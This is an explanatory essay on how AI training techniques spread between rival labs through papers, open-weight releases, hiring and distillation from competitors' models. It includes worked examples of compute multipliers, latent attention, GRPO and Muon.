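# How much algorithmic know-how already spreads between rival AI labs

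## What an AI lab knows that its rivals may not

Algorithmic know-how is the techniques, recipes and practical skill that let a company train a more capable AI model with the same computing power and data. Frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest current capability, have the most of it. People generally count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as frontier labs, and most also count xAI and Meta. Each lab keeps much of its training method secret, but rivals often arrive at similar methods through publications, new staff or their own research.

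Governments as well as competitors now have a stake in how much AI labs keep secret. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, in a dispute over the company's terms of service, and then designated the company a supply chain risk. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, writes that the threat alone set off a new round of debate about state control. The debate includes merging labs, because a government that controlled several could combine their chips, staff and secrets in a single project. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies and running their research like that of a national laboratory. In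 October, Ackerman (2026) called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

### Compute, data and technique

Compute is the total arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations. Data is the text and other material the model trains on, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve its prediction of the next token, and the error that remains is called the loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, lists compute, dataset size and model size as the primary factors, and their effect is regular enough that a developer can estimate an improvement before paying for the run. Algorithms are the methods that turn these inputs into a model, including the wiring of the network, the rule for updating the parameters and the choice of documents.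 A better algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a stylised example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A technique with a 2x compute multiplier, which has the same effect as doubling the hardware, would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million. By his account, every frontier lab regularly finds multipliers, often around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x and occasionally around 10x, and spends the savings on a more capable model.

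Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the techniques used in training. Two hypothetical labs each have 100 units of compute and share a technique worth 2x. Lab A also has its own technique worth 1.5x, and Lab B has a different one worth 1.2x. Lab A's effective compute is 100 × 2 × 1.5 = 300, and Lab B's is 100 × 2 × 1.2 = 240. A third lab with only the shared technique would need 150 units of compute to match Lab A.

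Real multipliers, unlike these, can change with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formalizes the multiplier as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method A runs on an amount of compute C, the gain f(C) is the number for which a new method A′ matches A's performance using C / f(C). The multiplier that people quote is the value of f at one chosen C, but for some techniques f varies greatly with C. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post of February 2026, illustrates this with the Transformer, the network design underneath today's large language models, and the LSTM, the older design that it replaced. If the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, the multiplier grew tenfold without any new idea in between. A trick may therefore be worth more to a merged lab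 with a very large training run than it was to the partner who brought it.

The size of a compute multiplier also depends on how researchers measure it. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how a Transformer keeps track of word order, uses the usual procedure. The researchers train the standard and altered models at several sizes, plot loss against compute for each, and read off how much compute the standard model would need to match the altered model's loss. The multiplier is the ratio of that compute to the compute the altered model used. Their model sizes are a factor of ten or more apart, and they warn that drawing straight lines across such gaps overestimates the multiplier. The choice of benchmark can also change the result. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which compares ways of selecting training documents, the method with the highest average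 multiplier optimises directly for the benchmarks on which the researchers then scored the models.

There is also a risk of counting the same gain twice. The February post, whose author says they have no experience training such models, describes a hypothetical lab that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. The lab buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then raise utilisation back to 60%. Someone could count the engineers' work as a 1.5x multiplier, but if they also count the new chips at full value, they count that 1.5x twice.

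Some techniques, if kept secret, give a lab an advantage that no efficiency multiplier measures well. Amodei distinguishes ideas that make an existing kind of training cheaper from ideas that add a new kind of training, and the February post also lists several important changes that are hard to express as efficiency gains.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The most careful attempt to define this kind of knowledge is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US research organisation RAND on how to protect it. The report defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that can "materially improve the efficiency, performance, deployability, or similar desirable features of AI systems", and sorts insights by the stage of a model's life they belong to.

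Training insights cover everything up to the end of the first long training run. They include the mixture-of-experts design, which reduces computation by sending each token through only part of the network, as well as settings that keep a run stable, ways of cleaning data, and findings about how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. Post-training insights change a finished base model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Inference insights are about running the model, and include storing its parameters at lower precision, managing memory when thousands of users write at once, and building software around the model that lets it use tools. The boundaries between these categories are loose. For example, RAND puts distillation, which means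 training one model on another's outputs, under inference in its main text and under training in an appendix.

The definition leaves out compute, raw datasets and trained parameters, known as weights. A method for cleaning web text is therefore an insight, but the cleaned text is not. The definition also leaves out public knowledge of machine learning, unless a company has built it into its own implementation. Weights are treated separately because someone who steals them can run that model at once, but has only that model. Someone who learns how a lab made the model can apply the method to each new generation, given enough compute, data and engineers.

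RAND names properties that decide how hard an insight is to keep:

- Size is the amount of information in it. A prompt format or a tuning trick fits into a few sentences, whereas a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access is the number of people who need it for their work. A small research team can keep some techniques to itself, but many have to reach the engineers who run the systems.
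- Medium is the place where it resides, such as a design document, a code repository, a slide for management or an expert's memory.
- Observability is the ease with which outsiders can infer it from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model.

An insight's value to whoever obtains it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which can end when something better comes along or when a rival makes the same discovery without a leak (independent rediscovery).

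RAND was studying theft, but these properties affect lawful spread just as much. A technique that can be explained in a sentence can also be explained in a job interview. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the Transformer's attention mechanism, which a stranger could pick up from an overheard phone call. The finding is informed opinion, based on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 experts whom RAND consulted in 2025, though it fits how the techniques look when written down. RAND did not try to measure the damage from losing any particular insight.

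### Four layers of know-how

One insight can exist in several forms at once. RAND gives the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. To see what rivals share, it helps to separate four layers: the fact that something works, the idea behind it, the written recipe, and the skill and software needed to run the recipe at scale.

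Reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning has all of them. Developers start with a model already trained on text. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises, and have it write out many step-by-step attempts. They then adjust its parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The result is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

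Any customer can see that reasoning models work by watching one take its time over a hard problem and get it right. RAND cites the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Just knowing that the approach works is valuable to a rival, because it helps the rival decide which experiments to fund. If the first attempts fail, the rival's researchers also know that the problem is probably in how they tried it.

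The idea, which fits into one sentence, is to reward the checked answer and let the model find its own way there. Seeing the behaviour does not quite reveal the idea, because more than one idea may produce it. The February post mentions claims that some methods without this kind of reinforcement learning do equally well.

A written recipe has to specify which problems to use, how to grade them, what stages to run in what order, and dozens of numerical settings. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) surveys outsiders' attempts to reproduce the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published for its reasoning model R1. One project planned to rebuild it in three steps: training a model to imitate worked reasoning produced by another model, then reinforcement learning on its own, then the full sequence combining the two. Other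 groups tried parts of it on a small scale, one with 40,000 mathematics problems and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Disagreement over details continued after publication. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found the literature on reinforcement learning for reasoning full of conflicting methods, with no coherent guidance on when to use which, and tested the common ones under a single set-up to sort them out. It also says that closed models make such analysis harder.

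Besides its training recipe, a lab has tacit know-how, which its staff can use but have not written down, and software that incorporates it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as relatively fragile and in need of very careful tuning, and calls keeping a massive run stable as much an engineering challenge as a machine learning one. Somebody has to recognise the early signs of a run going wrong and know which setting to change. Much of the software is specific to one company's chips and one size of model, so even valuable software may be of little use to other labs.

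jhallard goes further and doubts that the labs have a well-defined recipe at all. On this account success owes a depressing amount to luck, to guesses at settings under time pressure, and to faith that a trend from small runs will hold in a large one. Experiments turn out miraculously well and nobody can say why. This is one person's testimony, in an essay about why coercing a lab would backfire, so it leans towards the fragile and the human. But it sits comfortably with RAND's own caveat that a stolen recipe has value only for an actor with the compute, data and engineering talent to execute it.

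Judgement of this kind is hard to measure, but *TasteVal* (2026) attempts it for AI systems. It compares their taste in experiments with that of human experts by how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 units and the AI system needs 20, the system's multiplier is 2x, the same as if it had twice the hardware for experiments. The same logic would apply to a team of people. A lab whose researchers choose better experiments gets more findings from the same chips than a rival does, even if the rival has copied every recipe the lab has written down. However, this multiplier applies to research compute, so it can't simply be combined with the other multipliers in the calculation for a single training run.

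### What a merger could pool

A lab's private stock is the set of techniques it uses that its rivals do not yet have. In the example above, Lab A's private stock is the 1.5x trick and Lab B's is the 1.2x trick. If the two labs merge and both tricks work together, each unit of hardware does the work of 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 units without these techniques. On 100 units, the total is 360, which is 20% more than Lab A had alone and 50% more than Lab B had. The 2x technique adds nothing to the gain from merging, because both labs already had it. Running the merged lab on all 200 units would raise the total to 720, but that doubling comes from the extra chips and would occur even if the labs had already shared all their techniques.

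Lab A might not gain even the 20%. If the two tricks fix the same inefficiency in different ways, the merged lab picks the better one and Lab A gains nothing. The layers also overlap to different degrees. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that several companies could already produce good reasoning models, so in a merger they would gain nothing from sharing the fact or the idea, just as the labs in the example gain nothing from sharing the 2x technique. They could pool only their differences in recipe and skill. Skill also doesn't multiply like the tricks in the example, because two experienced teams still have to agree on how to run one training run.

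The know-how a merger adds depends on how much each partner knows privately and how much of that knowledge they have in common. Both change whenever a technique reaches a competitor, which happens most openly when its inventors publish it.

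## Papers, technical reports and open-weight models

### What the labs gave away

Much of the know-how that all AI labs share is public because a company published it. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer and the modern form of mixture-of-experts. In 2020 OpenAI published its scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, credits OpenAI and Google with many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

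For a decade, big technology companies recruited academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's February 2024 news report *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. University researchers built on the published results, and rival companies could read them too. OpenAI's GPT models, for example, use the transformer, a design that came from Google and gives GPT its T.

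How much a lab learns from a paper depends on what the lab already knows. In 2022 DeepMind published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training data. The compute in a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a larger model has to be trained on less text. OpenAI's 2020 formulas had favoured larger models. DeepMind trained hundreds of models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, it trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, Chinchilla beat an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

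Labs that had been following the older formulas got a substantial compute multiplier from the paper. But Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the result before DeepMind published it. He gives no source for this, though he talks regularly with researchers at the frontier labs. If he is right, DeepMind's closest competitors learned nothing new about training from the paper, and most of the benefit went to universities and to companies further behind.

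### The retreat from 2023

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long technical report that left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute and how the company built its dataset. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. That October, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an announcement from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), cited OpenAI as its example of a wider turn towards secrecy. Semafor attributed this to the commercial race that ChatGPT had started, with top AI firms asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

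Google DeepMind kept publishing openly for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it too had tightened its rules. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing anything. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the embargo covers work the company considers strategic, and repeats a remark by a current DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

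The Financial Times based its account of DeepMind's research restrictions on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the newspaper DeepMind had held back findings that made Google's own models look weak, and findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding these findings deprives rivals of little know-how, since it protects a reputation rather than techniques.

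Six months is a long delay. Even a rival that reads the paper the day the embargo ends still has to test the technique and then train a model with it, and Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for a training run. On those figures, the technique reaches a rival's finished model at least nine months after DeepMind was ready to publish, and the rival may well have found it independently by then. Such a late paper is more useful to universities and small companies than to OpenAI.

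The documents that accompany new models have also become shorter. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a safety report. Three weeks later it published a simplified, six-page model card (a summary of what a model is for and how it performed in tests). Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports the lawmakers' complaint that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". They were concerned about safety testing, but a card that lacks detail also gives rival engineers little to copy.

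### Measuring the silence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 points, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place at 14.

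Among the companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6 and Anthropic 5. Part of the fall comes from changes in how the index was compiled. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and required more useful answers on several of them. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to file a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

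The overall score matters less for the spread of know-how than its parts, because many of the indicators cover things like usage policies and bug bounties, which have no bearing on how to train a model. Scores on the relevant indicators look worse than the average. Among the inputs, companies were most secretive about training data and training compute. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the model itself, failing even an indicator that covers only basics such as size, components and architecture.

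The index can also understate how much technical know-how a lab has shared. DeepSeek scored only 32, yet it had published two of the most widely copied techniques of recent years. An engineer at another lab would learn far more from DeepSeek's papers than from the fuller disclosures of a company that documents its policies well but trains an ordinary model.

Code is another, more direct measure, because training code contains the settings and small decisions that papers leave out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used Epoch AI's list of notable models, chosen by hand for their performance, influence or historical importance. Of the 95 models from 2025, 80 came without their training code and 4 came with code under an open-source licence. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training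 durations for several of their most resource-intensive models.

Counts of papers don't show the same retreat, mainly because they mix different kinds of work. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and a set of leading universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The rest cover everything from applications to architecture, and the total doesn't show how many would help a competitor train a better model.

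In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke counted the publications that three companies list on their own sites: 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. Finke warns that a paper in DeepMind's index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. One commenter wrote that none of the labs publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, whereas publishing work in the natural sciences is fine, so DeepMind's science projects raise its total. Another wrote that frontier labs rarely share research that improves frontier models, although many still publish on safety.

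*How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds 107 safety papers with a co-author from Google DeepMind, 74 with one from OpenAI and 51 with one from Anthropic. Outsiders led many of these projects, and a lab employee joined or mentored them. A frontier lab can therefore look like an active publisher while keeping its training methods private.

The open literature has kept growing without the frontier labs, and more of it comes from China. Stanford HAI found that China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, and that it leads in total publications.

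### What an open-weight release reveals

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. To run it, a user also needs a configuration file, which lists dimensions such as the number of layers and the width of each layer, and code that tells the computer how to combine the parameters. The developer has to supply both for anyone to use the model, so the architecture becomes public whether or not the company writes a paper about it.

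A model's parameters reveal little about how the developer trained it. A rival can't work out from them which optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) the developer used, how it scheduled the run, or how it graded answers in reinforcement learning. For that the rival depends on the technical report, which can be as detailed or as vague as the developer likes. DeepSeek's reports are unusually detailed, and its V3 model and R1, which it built on V3, show what a rival can learn from the weights and what only from the reports.

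| What a rival would like to know | Where it can look | What DeepSeek made public |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Configuration file and model code | 256 expert blocks plus one that every token uses; 8 of the 256 run for each token; 37 billion parameters active at a time |
| Training method | Technical report | Multi-token prediction; a four-stage sequence of imitation and reinforcement learning for R1 |
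| Data mixture | Technical report, usually in vague terms | Total number of tokens, but not the list of sources or their proportions |
| Failed experiments | Rarely anywhere | A short account of two failures in the R1 report |

The last row lists two failures, a kind of result few companies publish. DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding each step of the model's reasoning as well as the final answer, and they tried a search method that breaks a solution into parts and explores the alternatives. Neither worked well enough at scale. Any lab about to spend money on either idea could learn from two short passages that a competent team had given up on it.

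Reports of that kind are easy to write and could save a reader a lot of work. Epoch AI found that most of the compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments rather than final training runs. This was true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can read everything their rivals publish. Epoch AI concludes that spillovers don't eliminate the cost of experiments. A lab can learn from a published recipe what worked on someone else's data and chips, but it still has to test whether the recipe works on its own.

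Most open-weight developers share a model's parameters but do not disclose its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, requires developers to give sufficiently detailed information about the training data. Without it, a model counts only as open-weight. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracks downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models whose developers disclosed their training data made up over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Licences became stricter over the same period, with more bans on commercial use and more demands for attribution. A licence limits what a company may do with the parameters, but it does not stop the company's engineers from studying the architecture and building a similar one.

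Buck thinks the missing data doesn't matter very much, and that outsiders can already use open-weight models to learn about many of the aspects of training they might care about, such as the reinforcement learning. But he is asking what an outsider needs to know to make AI safer. For an engineer trying to match a model's performance, the data may be among the most valuable things to know about. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its data and code along with its models. The model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this solely to careful selection and cleaning of data.

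That explanation is probably too simple. Epoch AI found that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with one-sixth as many tokens, but it treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound because the training pipeline included distillation. The gain from data curation alone is therefore uncertain, though neither account suggests that it is small.

### DeepSeek's latent attention

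DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024 to reduce the memory a model needs when generating text. For each token, every layer of a Transformer computes keys, which help determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and values, which carry the information that later tokens use. The software stores both in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token, and the cache grows with the length of the text.

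The layer does this many times in parallel, in units that engineers call heads. V3 has 128 heads. If each head stored a key and a value of 128 numbers, one token would take up 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers in each layer. MLA has the model learn to compress what it knows about the token first. If h is the layer's internal description of a token, the model computes

c = W₀h, K = W₁c, V = W₂c

where c has only 512 numbers, and the matrices W₀, W₁ and W₂ are part of what training adjusts. The software stores c and rebuilds the keys K and the values V when it needs them. It also stores 64 numbers that keep track of the token's position, which brings the total to 576, about 57 times fewer than 32,768.

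In a model with V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, the full cache for a text of 100,000 tokens would fill about 400 gigabytes. The compressed cache takes up about 7 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one chip. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93.3% less cache memory than the company's previous large model and cost 42.5% less to train. MLA accounts for only part of each saving, since V2 also stored its cached numbers at lower precision, and much of the training saving came from its mixture-of-experts design. MLA mostly makes a model more efficient to run. Each chip can serve more users, which leaves more chips for research, but this gain is hard to capture in the multiplier for a single training run.

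Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to MLA, changes to the mixture-of-experts design, and multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead. It also compares them with the general trend, in which new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek similarly treats V3 as a point on the expected curve of falling costs. He runs a competing company and was arguing for export controls, so he had a reason to play down the achievement. But if V3 was on the curve, the closed labs had presumably made similar savings by then, with these techniques or others.

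Other open labs quickly adopted the design. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used MLA in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, along with a mixture-of-experts layout close to V3's. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads. These changes are easy to see because both companies published their configurations.

### GRPO and Muon

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a way of assigning credit in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published it in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning and used it a year later to train R1. When a model attempts a problem, the training software has to determine whether the attempt was better or worse than expected. The older standard method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. For a large language model,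 the second network is typically about as large as the model itself, and both have to fit in memory.

DeepSeek's researchers dropped the second network. They have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare each attempt with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab that uses GRPO therefore needs problems that its model solves only some of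 the time, and finding them takes know-how that the formula doesn't contain.

DeepSeek presented the gain as a saving in memory and gave no compute multiplier for it. GRPO is also a better example than MLA of what a technical report adds to a set of weights, because nobody could have found it by examining R1's parameters. Once published, it took a few lines of code to implement, and Alibaba used it the same year for its mathematics models. In July 2025 Alibaba's researchers published a modified version after they found GRPO unstable in long training runs on mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek could then read about the flaw and a possible fix for free.

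The optimiser Muon spread even further. Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, developed it on small models and published it openly in late 2024. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of the update separately for each parameter. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. In February 2025 Moonshot published changes that it said made Muon work on large models too. It reported that Muon then needed only about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss, a 2x multiplier that is large by the standards Amodei described.

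Kimi K2 then described what Moonshot had added to use Muon on a very large run. Some scores inside the attention layers tended to grow until they destabilized training, so the company's engineers scaled down the responsible parameters whenever the scores passed a limit. They reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. Knowledge of which warning sign to watch and how to respond usually stays inside a lab. Zhipu AI also used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model that summer. In February 2026 its GLM-5 incorporated sparse attention, another DeepSeek technique, which compares each token with only a selected part of the earlier text. DeepSeek had released the technique only the previous September, when it also cut the price of access to its models by more than half.

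### Why the flow is lopsided

All these examples of adoption come from open labs, partly because those are the labs that publish their methods. Outsiders can't look up whether the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use latent attention or Muon. In August 2025, OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss, which save cache memory with an older method in which attention heads share keys and values. That is weak evidence about its flagship models, because a company has little reason to reveal its best design in an open release.

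Nothing stops frontier labs from using what open labs publish. Epoch AI notes that labs with little compute, which include most open labs, can copy labs with more compute, and that those labs can copy them in turn, more easily if their models are open. A frontier lab has the staff to read every technical report within days of its release and the chips to test the promising ideas at several scales. In return, it publishes safety research, a model card and sometimes a small open model.

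Publishing a technique can widen the gap between an open lab and a closed competitor, even though the open lab loses nothing it had before. Suppose the closed lab has 100 units of compute, the open lab has 10, and both use the same shared techniques. The closed lab also has a private technique that multiplies its effective compute by 1.5, and the open lab has one that multiplies its own by 1.3. Leaving out the shared techniques, the closed lab has 150 units of effective compute and the open lab has 13, a ratio of about 11.5. If the open lab publishes its technique and the two techniques work together, the closed lab rises to 195 units and the ratio to 15. If the closed lab publishes instead, the open lab rises to 19.5 units and the ratio falls to about 7.7.

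The closed lab may gain more than 1.3x from such a technique, because some techniques are worth more in larger runs. It may also gain less if it doesn't adopt the technique. Epoch AI suggests that labs with little compute have more reason to risk unproven methods that might save a lot of it, while a lab with runs many times larger has more to lose from a failure and may keep to methods it trusts. The public record covers what a lab's rivals have read, but not what they have adopted.

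Open labs do get something back. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued, among other things, that outside developers would improve Meta's models. Open labs also learn from one another, as Moonshot and Zhipu did from DeepSeek. This exchange is roughly reciprocal, but closed labs don't share in return, so open labs get only what they can extract from the closed labs' products. They may extract a lot, since training on closed models' outputs is part of the reason open models are a fairly short distance behind the frontier.

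### Labs that changed sides

Meta was the most prominent Western company to release its best models openly, and it has since moved furthest from that practice. By April 2026, when Epoch AI reviewed the field, Meta had reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed model. Its next generation, codenamed Avocado, would reportedly be closed at first. Just before publication, Epoch AI added that Meta apparently planned to offer open versions "eventually". Competitors would then still learn the architecture after a delay of Meta's choosing, much as they learn from DeepMind's embargoed papers.

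Alibaba had not made as clear a break. Its Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models, and Stanford HAI counted 11 notable models from the company in 2025, behind only OpenAI and Google. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was shifting towards closed releases. The company's openness had never extended much beyond weights and technical reports, as its score of 26 on the transparency index shows.

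The Chinese search company Baidu had been committed to closed models, but after DeepSeek released R1, it published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models and cited DeepSeek as a motive. Several other Chinese labs followed DeepSeek's example. As of April 2026, Epoch AI had no report that Baidu had reversed the decision.

The reasons for such moves are mostly commercial or political. Epoch AI's list includes government strategy, the convictions of chief executives and business incentives. These have little to do with whether a technique is worth protecting, so the supply of public know-how can shrink or grow quickly when a few companies change their minds. But a company that closes its next model can't withdraw what it has already released. Llama's architecture and Meta's detailed account of how it trained Llama 3 remain available to any lab. Companies also sell access to closed models, and some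 of their customers may be building competing ones.

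## Training on a rival model's outputs

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A company can do something similar with a competitor's model if it collects enough of that model's answers. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale.

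### Probabilities and text

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave distillation its name in 2015. In their version, the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

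where T, the temperature, is a setting that the developer chooses. The student's probabilities, qᵢ, come from its own scores in the same way. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

at every position in a text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is about 0.76, and it would fall to about 0.39 if the student matched the teacher. The student learns both the right answer and that Sydney is a more likely wrong answer than Melbourne. A higher temperature makes such details more prominent. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 68%, 19% and 12%.

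This strict form of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A developer can easily arrange both for its own models, but a customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text. People also use "distillation" to mean training on that text, which Epoch AI considers inaccurate. Nearly all the disputes of 2026 are about this looser kind.

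In the looser kind, the developer treats the teacher's answer as ordinary training text. The loss for each token is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. For Canberra in the example, the loss is 0.69. A single answer of Canberra gives the student no information about Sydney. But if the developer collects many answers to the same question, about 7% of them will name Sydney, and the average loss will approach the strict loss at T = 1. The developer can therefore get the same information from text as from the probabilities, but needs many more answers.

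A developer chooses a skill, writes prompts that call for it, collects the teacher model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student model on the rest. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

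Besides supplying answers to imitate, a teacher can write the problems that the student practises on, or grade the student's attempts to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it saw Chinese labs use its model Claude for grading as well as for answers.

### What the student's developers don't learn

A student model trained on R1's worked solutions learns to write similar ones, but its developers do not learn how DeepSeek got R1 to write them. The solutions do not show which problems DeepSeek used, what the stages of training were or which settings failed. Of the four layers of know-how, the developers already had the fact that reasoning models work, and distillation gives them the result of the recipe but not the recipe or the skill.

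A lab that has a rival model's outputs but not the method used to train it must collect new outputs to copy each improvement. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a MiniMax distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If the account is accurate, MiniMax found it easier to copy the improvement than to reproduce it, whether or not its engineers could have done so.

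Distillation therefore narrows the gap in labs' benchmark scores more than the gap in their know-how, so comparing scores can make two labs' techniques look closer than they are. According to The Straits Times, the Shanghai team, which used distillation itself, warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the breakthroughs of more advanced companies.

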